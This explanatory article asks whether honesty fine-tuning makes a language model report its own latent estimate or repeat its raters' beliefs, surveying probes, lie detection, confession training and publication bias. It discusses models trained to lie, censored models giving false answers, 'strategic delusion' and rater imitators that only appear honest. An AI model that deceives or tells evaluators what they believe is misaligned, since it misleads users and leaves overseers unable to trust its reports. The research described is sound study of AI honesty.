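# Does honesty fine-tuning bring out a language model's own estimate or replace it with its raters' beliefs?

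## What does it mean to surface a model's estimate or to install its raters' beliefs?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of documents, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid certain kinds of output. Honesty fine-tuning is the part of this later training that uses examples or rewards to favour answers that someone has judged truthful, or answers in which the model admits ignorance or an earlier falsehood. The model may already hold an estimate of whether a claim is true, perhaps a better one than most of its training text would suggest, and honesty fine-tuning may bring the model to report that estimate. Or it may teach the model to repeat what its raters believe. In both cases, the model will often look more honest than before.

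### Text prediction and what follows it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in the first stage, the training algorithm responds to the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside its network. The size of each mistake, called the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is one bit for a probability of one half and two bits for a quarter. Training lowers the average loss over billions of such predictions to produce a base model.

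That formula has no term for whether a sentence is true. If a sentence ends in "works" 71 times out of 100 in the training text, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "works" a probability of 0.71, whether or not the claim is true. In practice, the probability also depends on the surrounding words, since an advertisement and a critical review would probably end the sentence differently.

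Post-training is all training after text prediction. It includes both fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes it more likely to produce the kind that scored well.

### The supplement

In an invented case, a company sells a supplement that it says improves memory, but the supplement does nothing. In 71% of the papers on the question, the authors conclude that it works, perhaps because journals prefer favourable trials. Of the people who rate the model's answers, 70% agree with those papers. But the model's internal computation supports a probability of only 0.3 that the supplement works.

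An answer about the supplement could track four things. The first is the truth. The second is the corpus consensus, the answer found in most of the training documents that address a question. The third is the rater consensus, which is what the people or models that label or score the training answers agree is true. These raters often work from a model specification, a developer's written description of how its model should behave. The fourth is the model's latent estimate, here 0.3, which exists whether or not it ever appears in an answer. The corpus and rater figures are nearly equal in this example, at 71% and 70%, and such agreement is common because raters read the same literature. A plain "yes" from the model therefore does not reveal which of the two it came from.

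The latent estimate is the hardest of these to define. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a good way of ascribing beliefs to an AI system should predict its behaviour where it acts competently and correspond naturally to the computations that cause that behaviour. Researchers look for such computations with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activations. Hidden knowledge is what researchers can read from the activations but cannot find in the model's outputs or output probabilities.

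It is not yet known whether a real model could hold an estimate of 0.3 when 71% of the literature supports the claim. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that earlier studies found inside models as consistency with the majority of training examples. If models encoded nothing else, the latent estimate would be near 0.71, and there would be no separate estimate to surface. However, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models tend to prefer the correct answer when their training text contradicts itself, though this might not hold when the falsehoods form a coherent system.

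### Truthful and honest

Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate truthfulness and honesty in terms of probability. An answer *y* to a question about some quantity *Y* is truthful if *Y* equals *y*. It is honest if the model, given what it has observed, considers no other value more probable. If the model's latent estimate that the supplement works is 0.3, the honest answer to "Does the supplement work?" is "no", which is also true. If the estimate were 0.6, "yes" would be honest but false, and a model that answered "no" because its raters were sceptics would be truthful but dishonest.

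The two sets of definitions treat "I don't know" differently. Evans and colleagues count a system that states nothing as trivially honest, so the answer passes. Friedl and colleagues require an answer to report a value, and "I don't know" reports none. Neither definition requires the model to state a probability. "About 30% likely" reveals more than "no", and the relevant standard for such answers is calibration, which means that about 30% of the claims to which the model assigns 30% should turn out true.

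Many tests of honesty really measure accuracy, according to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). It measured the two separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. So if a model gives more true answers after honesty fine-tuning, that alone is weak evidence that it has begun to report what it finds most probable.

### The forms of honesty fine-tuning

**Example answers.** Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same loss as before. If the raters write the answers about the supplement, 70% of the examples will affirm that it works, and the model minimizes its loss by affirming it 70% of the time. The base model had already learned from the papers to give "works" a probability of 0.71, for a loss of 0.49 bits on that label and 1.79 bits on "does not work". Training on the raters' answers therefore changes the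 model very little.

With **preference ratings**, raters score or compare answers that the model has produced, and reinforcement learning favours the winners. Often a second model learns to predict the ratings and is used in place of the raters. This training gives a majority view more weight than its share of the raters. If each rater gives one point to an answer they agree with, and 70% agree with "it works", that answer earns 0.7 points on average and "it does not" earns 0.3. The model then earns the most reward by saying "it works" every time, unless the developers also penalise it for straying from its starting point. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) notes the more general problem that people do not always like what is true.

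**Training to say "I don't know".** An early recipe comes from Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*. They sample several answers from the model, compare each with a reference answer, and call the share that match the expected accuracy. In their worked example the model names the right dwarf from *The Lord of the Rings* in three tries out of ten, an expected accuracy of 0.3. They then build the training answer in one of several ways:

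- If the share reaches a chosen threshold, the model trains on a correct answer; below it, on an apology for not knowing.
- The threshold stays, but a correct answer now carries a statement of confidence, such as a remark that the model is not completely sure.
- Every sample stays in the data, with an apology in place of each wrong one. The dwarf question yields three correct answers and seven apologies.

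Now suppose that the reference answer for the supplement is the raters' majority view, "it works", and that the model's ten samples follow its latent estimate. Three samples say it works and match the reference, while seven say it doesn't and fail to match. Depending on the method, the model then trains on an affirmation, a hedged affirmation, an apology, or a mixture of affirmations and apologies. None of these methods trains it on "it does not work", its answer in seven of the ten samples, so when the reference answer is wrong, they treat the model's knowledge as ignorance.

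A more recent version replaces example answers with a reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the model's own estimate, "it works" has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, "I don't know" has 0, and "it does not work" has +0.4. The honest answer pays best, provided that the grader knows the truth. If a randomly chosen rater does the grading instead, the signs swap: affirming earns +0.4 and denying earns −0.4. (On a yes-or-no question abstaining never beats the better of the two answers. It pays on open questions, where even the best guess may have a chance of only 0.3.)

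The results of Wei and colleagues show how much the choice of format matters. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult, and averaged the results. Fine-tuning the model on example answers raised its share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2%, because every example contained an answer and the model learned always to give one. Training with the three-valued reward instead lowered the share to 20.5%. The share of correct answers hardly changed, from 32.1% before this training to 31.0% after, so the improvement came from guessing less rather than learning more facts. This is a real gain in honesty, but it was measured on questions with settled reference answers, where raters' beliefs do not differ from the truth.

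**Training to admit an earlier falsehood.** In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level questions. The model's first reply is correct in one conversation and false in the other. The user then asks whether that reply was true, and the model truthfully answers "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues train on both of the model's replies in each conversation, so they deliberately teach it to give a false answer half the time and then admit it. GPT-4.1 itself wrote the questions with their right and wrong answers, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, checked the answers. The raters here are therefore models, and one of them is the model being trained. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) also used confessions of this sort, along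 with a second format in which the model answers honestly although its instructions encourage deception.

Neither data set needs to mention supplements. Suppose the trained model has just called the supplement effective, and a user asks whether that was true. The model will answer "no" if it uses its latent estimate, and "yes" if it has learned what its raters would call true.

### How the two hypotheses differ

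Surfacing is training that changes what a model reports without changing its latent estimate. Installing is training that makes the model report the belief held by its raters or stated in its specification, whatever its latent estimate was. Surfacing would produce a direct reporter, which answers with its own estimate, and installing would produce a rater imitator, which answers with what its evaluator would judge true. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced this distinction in 2021, calling the two models "direct translator" and "human simulator", as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts. Friedl and colleagues prefer "evaluation simulator" for the second, because the evaluator need not be human. They prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee a direct reporter.

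On most training questions the raters are right and the model agrees with them, so the direct reporter and the rater imitator give the same answers and earn the same reward. The hypotheses' predictions differ on other questions, such as those about the supplement in the table, which does not appear in the training data.

| What researchers can check | Surfacing predicts | Installing predicts |
|---|---|---|
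| Subjects absent from the training data | Answers improve there too | Little improvement |
| The same training with new raters, most of whom doubt the supplement | The model still puts the chance at 0.3 | The answer turns from "yes" to "no" |
| Questions on which the raters err and the model's estimate is better | Answers depart from the raters | Answers repeat the raters' error |

Improvement on unrelated subjects is the weakest of these signs. Raters are right about most things, so an imitator that has learned what they generally accept would improve there too. Changing the raters is a better test, although new raters may differ in strictness or taste as well as in their beliefs. Truthfulness is a poor guide here, because sceptical raters would make an imitator's answer about the supplement true without making the model any more honest. Departures from the raters are the strongest sign,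 but only if they go towards the latent estimate, because a model can also disagree with its raters by mistake. Researchers therefore need questions on which they know the raters are wrong, and an independent measure of the model's estimate.

Better scores will not do instead. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy can rise both when fine-tuning brings out a latent ability and when it teaches a new one. They propose to count the information that training writes into the weights. One adds up the loss on each training label when the model first meets it, and subtracts the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of fresh examples:

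EDL = Σ (loss on label *i* before training on it − average test loss of the finished model)

An ability the model already has should take few bits to bring out. But a low count would not do much to show whether fine-tuning surfaced the model's estimate or installed its raters' beliefs. A base model is trained on a lot of text about what people believe, so learning to report the common opinion may take as few bits as learning to report its own estimate.

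Installing can also take more than one form. The model might affirm the supplement while its latent estimate stays at 0.3, or the estimate itself might rise. Evans and colleagues called the second outcome "strategic delusion" and warned that if training rewards both honesty and a falsehood, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. The model would then be wrong but still honest by their definition and that of Friedl and colleagues. These outcomes are hard to tell apart. In *Did you lie*, a comparison of lie detectors, methods that read activations or output probabilities reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie (chance is 0.50).

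### Suppression and mixtures

Honesty fine-tuning might do less than either hypothesis supposes and only weaken a habit of suppression. Casademunt and colleagues study a natural case, Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. Weakening the habit brings out the facts, but the resulting answer need not be the latent estimate. If earlier post-training had taught a model to dodge questions about supplements, removing that habit might produce either "probably not" or the verdict of 71% of the papers.

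In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had a model guess the gender of blog authors, then trained versions of it on its own reasoning, some with correct conclusions and others with false ones. In four of the trained versions, official Chinese framing fell by about 14 percentage points on the censorship questions of Casademunt and colleagues, and the drop was the same whether the conclusions were correct or false. Further training of almost any kind may weaken such a habit, so a study of honesty fine-tuning needs a comparison model that received as much training on something else.

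The training could also surface the model's own estimate on some questions and install the raters' beliefs on others. A model might repeat its raters' beliefs about health claims, where the training data included hundreds of confident labels, but report its own estimate on an obscure metallurgy question that no rater labeled. An average over all questions would hide this difference. To separate the two effects, researchers have to record the raters' majority answer and the model's own estimate for each question, then look at the questions where they disagree.

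## Can a model trained on text hold an estimate that differs from what most of the text says?

Honesty fine-tuning can bring out an estimate that differs from what most of the text says only if the base model already has one. If 71% of the papers on the supplement conclude that it works, it is not obvious where an estimate of 0.3 would come from. Whether the model could form one depends on what produced the 71% figure, and on whether the rest of the training text gives the model a reason to discount it.

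### How most papers can support a useless supplement

Suppose that 100 labs test the supplement, which does nothing. Each uses the usual threshold of statistical significance, which a useless treatment passes by chance about one time in twenty. So 5 labs find an effect, and all 5 publish. The other 95 find nothing, and only 2 of them publish. The literature then consists of 7 papers, of which 5 (71%) are favourable, even though no lab lied or miscalculated.

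Real filters can be strong too. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison between ordinary psychology papers and Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Authors reported positive results in 96% of the 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of the 71 Registered Reports. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) subtracts the share of findings that hold up from the share the literature presents as successful. For psychology this gives 92% − 36% = 56 percentage points, which Chauhan offers only as an order of magnitude.

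Someone who read only the seven papers would probably believe the supplement works. Suppose the corpus also contains reports of attempts to repeat similar findings, 30% of which succeeded. A reader who treated the supplement as a typical case would put its chances at 0.3, regardless of how many of the seven papers were favourable. A reader who also knew the labs' publishing habits could put them lower. If the supplement worked and each trial had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, about 80 of the 100 labs would have favourable results to publish, and the other 20 would publish an average of 0.4 null papers in total. Nearly every paper would then be favourable, so two null papers out of seven are evidence against the supplement.

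Published text contains information that could be used for this kind of discount. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates a finding's chance of replicating from its p-value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce a result that strong. Across experimental economics, psychology and experimental social science, these forecasts had a lower average squared error than prediction markets in which people bet on the outcomes. Researchers' opinions also help predict replication. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four forecasting projects. By the count in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, the markets were right about 76 of 104 findings and the surveys about 68 of 103.

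So a corpus can support an estimate of 0.3 even when most of the papers on the question support the opposite conclusion. It is less clear whether learning to predict text leads a model to work out that estimate. The model needs the 71% to predict what another paper on the supplement will conclude. The 0.3 would help it predict other documents, such as a report from a lab that tries to repeat the trial.

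### Averaging over many writers

A model can outperform the people whose text it learned from when their errors cancel out. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter models on transcripts of online chess games by players rated below a ceiling. The models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500.

They surpassed their sources only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable output. At temperature 1, the model samples in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable output. Suppose that in some position the players find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. At temperature 1 the model blunders as often as they do, but near 0 it almost always plays the right move.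 Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that reproduces the mixture of its sources cannot beat the best of them, while a low temperature acts as a majority vote. The vote also requires diverse sources. A third model, with a ceiling of 1500, failed to surpass its sources, and Zhang and colleagues point to a lack of diversity in its data.

The chess models beat the players they learned from by choosing the most common move, but this doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. For the supplement, a vote makes things worse, because it turns a 71% "yes" into a 100% "yes".

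Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and distinguish it from two others, skill selection and skill generalization. They invented a world of people and places, simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about it, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the paragraphs. In the denoising experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and was wrong at random about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it contradicted most of what it had read, since four in five statements were false. But because the errors were random, the correct answer was still more common than any one wrong answer.

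Skill selection can work even when a shared misconception would make a simple vote wrong. It requires people to write mostly about what they know, so that well-informed people supply most of the text on each topic. Abreu and colleagues got high accuracy from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough of them and they kept closely to their own subjects. The supplement fails this condition because most of the labs that write about it got a lucky result, and the statisticians who would doubt them write about other topics.

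In skill generalization, the model combines facts that no single expert knew together. If one expert knows who founded a town and another knows where the founder was born, a model may combine the two to say where the town's founder was born, because storing the separate facts and combining them is simpler than memorizing every combination. This is closest to what the supplement requires, since the model would have to connect "findings of this kind replicate 30% of the time" with "this is a finding of that kind". But the experts in the generalization experiments made no errors, so those experiments could not show a model giving a correct answer when most experts are wrong.

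### Errors that follow a rule

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained language models on two versions of a text containing 5,000 mathematical problems. Both versions gave one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, so truth and falsehood were equally frequent. The errors were random in one version, while in the other a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem.

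The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This can mislead. Suppose that errors take ten forms and a model has learned only that half of all answers are wrong. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so the correct answer wins every comparison although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore counts all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

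share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers)

A model that copies the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct answer wins the pairwise comparison | Random errors: share for the correct answer | One false rule: share for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
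| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against random errors was 59.0%, and a second corpus with a different generator gave 59.4%. The smaller models in the table do not favour the correct answer. Part of their shortfall is an artefact, because small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred in the training text. The pairwise comparison would have suggested a strong preference for the correct answer at every size, and at 86 million parameters it made the excess over 50% look about four times as large.

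The correct answer had no advantage over a single false rule at any size. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and about half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length.

An earlier version of the paper made the broader claim that models favour the truth more strongly when the competing falsehoods are more complicated. Its main evidence was that the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. On the corrected measure, the correct answer's share went from 47.9% to 47.8%, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. The result seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and about 50% against one false rule. It fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% when a single digit of the problem determined which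 wrong answer appeared. Even then, where Krestnikov checked, the correct answer remained more probable than the particular wrong answer used in training, and the low share may partly reflect weaker arithmetic. In an unexplained exception, the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters against one false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem.

The supplement's papers are split 71 to 29, and Krestnikov also varied the proportions. When 60% of the text followed a single false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. The pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. Random errors did much less harm. When they outnumbered correct answers four to one, the correct answer still had a share of 36.1%. It would have had 20% if the models had copied the frequencies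 in the text.

Publication bias looks more like the single false rule. The five lucky labs all report the same result, and a model can predict it from the question alone, because a paper that tests whether a treatment helps will probably conclude that it does. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) notes that pooled results from published studies differ from those of large preregistered replications in a consistent direction. Popular misconceptions are also consistent. People who wrongly believe that cracking your knuckles causes a disease all name arthritis. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) hints that models pick up such shared errors. Three models' average bias on forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, though across only five categories of question.

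The comparison is limited because Krestnikov's main corpora contain only problems and solutions, whereas real training text also includes failed replications and articles about why null results go unpublished. The supplement papers agree with one another but conflict with some of this text, and a large model might use that conflict to discount the papers. Krestnikov makes no claims about models of commercial size.

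### Larger models and popular misconceptions

Larger models do not automatically avoid shared errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, with reference answers written by the same researchers. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

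Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the training text better, including its falsehoods. But they had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which partly explains its low score. A false answer also does not prove that the model had no better estimate. Changing the prompt made GPT-3 more truthful but did not raise the share of answers that were both true and informative, which suggests that the model mostly became more evasive.

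The finding is now mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues added better scores from newer systems, though these still fell well short of the human baseline. Some of the newer systems, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, had learned from human ratings, so their scores do not show that base models had improved. In 2025, *The MASK Benchmark* found that larger models were more accurate, although its questions were not designed around misconceptions. The 2021 result shows that a larger model can mimic common errors better, but not that increasing a model's size always has this effect.

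### How a truth signal can form

Knowing whether a document is reliable can help a model predict the rest of it, even though text prediction does not reward truth directly. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues develop this idea in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If an article has already called the moon landing a hoax, it is more likely to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. The researchers checked whether falsehoods cluster this way in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were marked certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

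They then built a small artificial language in which each example states two facts, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. Either both answers are correct or both are replaced with random words. A model that has memorized the facts can therefore check the first statement to help predict the second answer. This reduces loss by up to one bit per example when half of the examples are correct. When 99% are correct, the reduction is only about 0.08 bits, but the model still developed an internal signal of whether a statement was true. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and its activations abruptly began to separate true statements from false ones after about 7,500. It also became less confident of the correct second answer when the first statement was false.

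Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. The correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A probe separated true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy. Pushing the model's activations in the "true" direction raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

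This shows how a base model could come to represent something like truth without any raters. But in the artificial language, the true answer to a question is the frequent one, and the false answers are random. The experiment therefore resembles Krestnikov's case of random errors and cannot show what happens when the frequent answer is false.

A model might get around this by learning which sources are unreliable on subjects where the truth is well known, then applying that to the supplement. If papers with tiny samples and boastful abstracts tend to make other claims the model can identify as false, it would predict text better by giving those papers less weight. Neither set of experiments tests this.

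*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) proposes judging a claim's truth by whether it holds up when the setting changes, rather than by its probability under the training text, since people can repeat a falsehood until it becomes probable. A claim that finds support in ordinary journals but little in Registered Reports would fail this test. Ordinary text prediction does not require a model to apply the test, though a model might learn to.

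### Predicting which findings replicate

Researchers can test models more directly on findings that others have tried to replicate. A model that had learned only the published conclusions would expect nearly all of these findings to replicate.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had four models play the participants in 14 studies and checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. Nine of the studies had replicated with human volunteers and five had not. The headline result is an F1 score of 77% for Mistral 7B, on the 11 studies for which it gave usable answers. F1 combines how often a prediction of success was right with how many of the successes the model found. The reported rates imply that Mistral was right about 8 of the 11 studies. Someone who predicted that every study would replicate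 would have been right about 7, with an F1 score of 78%. That person would have missed all four failures, while Mistral caught three, but the sample is too small to settle much. The human replications date from 2018, so the models' training data may include their results.

A larger project avoids some of these problems. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 preregistered survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read. This is good evidence that a model can estimate results absent from its training text. It does not show that a model can estimate correctly when the literature is misleading, because the project did not select questions on which the published papers were wrong.

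Other simulations find too many effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects but also produced significant results where the original researchers had found none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports the same tendency. A model might do this because it learned from a literature that is missing null results. A simpler explanation is that simulated participants often give nearly identical answers, which makes small differences between groups look very large. Saynova and colleagues saw effect sizes as high as 21.6, while none in the human studies exceeded 2.0.

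The largest direct test is the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received claims from social and behavioural science papers, usually with effect sizes and p-values, and estimated the probability that each would replicate. The organizers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Ten teams entered the first round, which had 132 claims, and none beat that baseline.

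The organizers then released the first-round outcomes as training data. All 15 teams in the next round beat the baseline on 130 new claims, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compare the claims that the teams rated most and least likely to replicate:

| Round | Claims scored | Teams better than the baseline | Replication rate, top-rated fifth | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
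|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The improvement after the first round suggests that the systems learned from actual replication outcomes how far to discount published claims, rather than knowing this from the start. But seven of the teams in the second round were new, and the rules allowed any automated method, so the competition was not a clean test of what language models know. Earlier automated systems did no better than the first-round entries. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that theirs failed to separate replicable claims from the rest.

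A model can also have useful knowledge and still make poor forecasts. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models experimental results from biology and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But their Brier scores were no better than a constant forecast of 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Similarly, a model could rank the supplement below treatments that work and still give it a probability that is too high or too low. However, the models in this test were given the raw evidence, so they did not have to correct for a filtered literature.

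Most of these tests use models that have already had post-training, which makes it hard to tell where any bias came from. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for the research puzzles in recent papers. Human authors proposed a null hypothesis, that an expected effect would be absent, in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. Base models did not consistently propose null hypotheses more often than their fine-tuned counterparts, so post-training is unlikely to be the whole cause. The missing null results in the training text are another plausible cause, though a model that rarely proposes a null hypothesis might still rate it as probable when asked.

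Lee outlines a more direct test but has not run it. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry, show models each trial's hypothesis and design without its outcome, and ask for the probability of success. Lee expects the models to be too optimistic about the trials that failed. Testing both base models and their post-trained versions could also show whether the optimism was there before raters scored any answers.

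## How do researchers detect knowledge that a model does not state?

If researchers ask a model how likely a clinical trial is to succeed, as Lee proposes, they learn only what the model states, which may differ from its latent estimate. They can look for that estimate with probes, or ask about the same fact in many ways and see which questions bring out the right answer.

### How a probe works

As a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, for every word. A truth probe is a small formula that turns one such list into a probability that the sentence is true. Researchers usually build one in five steps:

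1. They collect statements that they know to be true or false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used 800 of each.
2. They run every statement through the model and record one layer's activations at the last word.
3. They fit a formula that separates the true statements from the false ones.
4. They repeat this for other layers and keep a layer whose probe also works on statements left out of the fitting.
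5. They apply the probe to new statements. The model's own weights never change.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways to fit the formula. One simple way is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. Suppose that a layer produced only two numbers per statement, and that they averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference, (2, 0), is the truth direction. A new statement with activations (2.6, 5) scores 2 × 2.6 + 0 × 5 = 5.2. The midpoint between the two averages scores 4, so the new statement is 1.2 above it, and the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−1.2), converts this to a probability of 0.77. The second number, which might record the sentence's length, has no effect because its average is the same for true and false statements.

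A probe can find information that the model never uses. Schouten and colleagues checked for this in Llama 2 13B by shifting the activations of a premise along the truth direction. When they shifted a supporting premise towards "false", the probability that the probe assigned to the conclusion fell by at most about ten percentage points. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model draws inferences, but the researchers measured the effect with the same direction, not in the model's answers.

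### Measuring hidden knowledge

A probe that sorts single statements well may only be detecting whether the model is uncertain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measure knowledge one question at a time. They collect plausible answers, give each a score, and form every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs)

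K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, so K can measure both what a model expresses and what it holds internally.

Gekhman and colleagues give a real example from Google's Gemma 2 9B. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

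| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

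Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. Gemma does better when asked to check each answer, but it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", and a tie gets no credit. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. This single question is weak evidence, because a random ordering of the six answers would also get all eight pairs right one time in 15.

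The test for hidden knowledge therefore uses averages over many questions. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K is higher with an internal score than with any external one, by more than chance would explain. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the model's probability of generating an answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the model's probability of calling the answer correct.

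They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and product manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and another model compared these with the reference answer. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model had also produced. Otherwise, the probe might have learned which questions the model could answer, or which answers the model was unlikely to produce.

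The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative improvement was 40% (for example, a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70), ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when the count also required that no other wording of the correct answer had appeared and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

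This knowledge was hard to use. When Gekhman and colleagues chose the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they also added the reference answer to the samples. The probe could often identify the right answer, but it could not get the model to generate it.

The size of the gap depends on how well researchers measure each side. A better probe could widen it, and better prompts could narrow it. Gekhman and colleagues did not optimise their prompts. Much of the reduction in Llama's gap to 14% came from simply asking the model to check an answer. K also measures only how the answers are ranked. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first with a probability of 0.465, which means it rated even its top answer as more likely wrong than right. In the supplement example, a ranking could not show whether the latent estimate was 0.3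 or 0.1.

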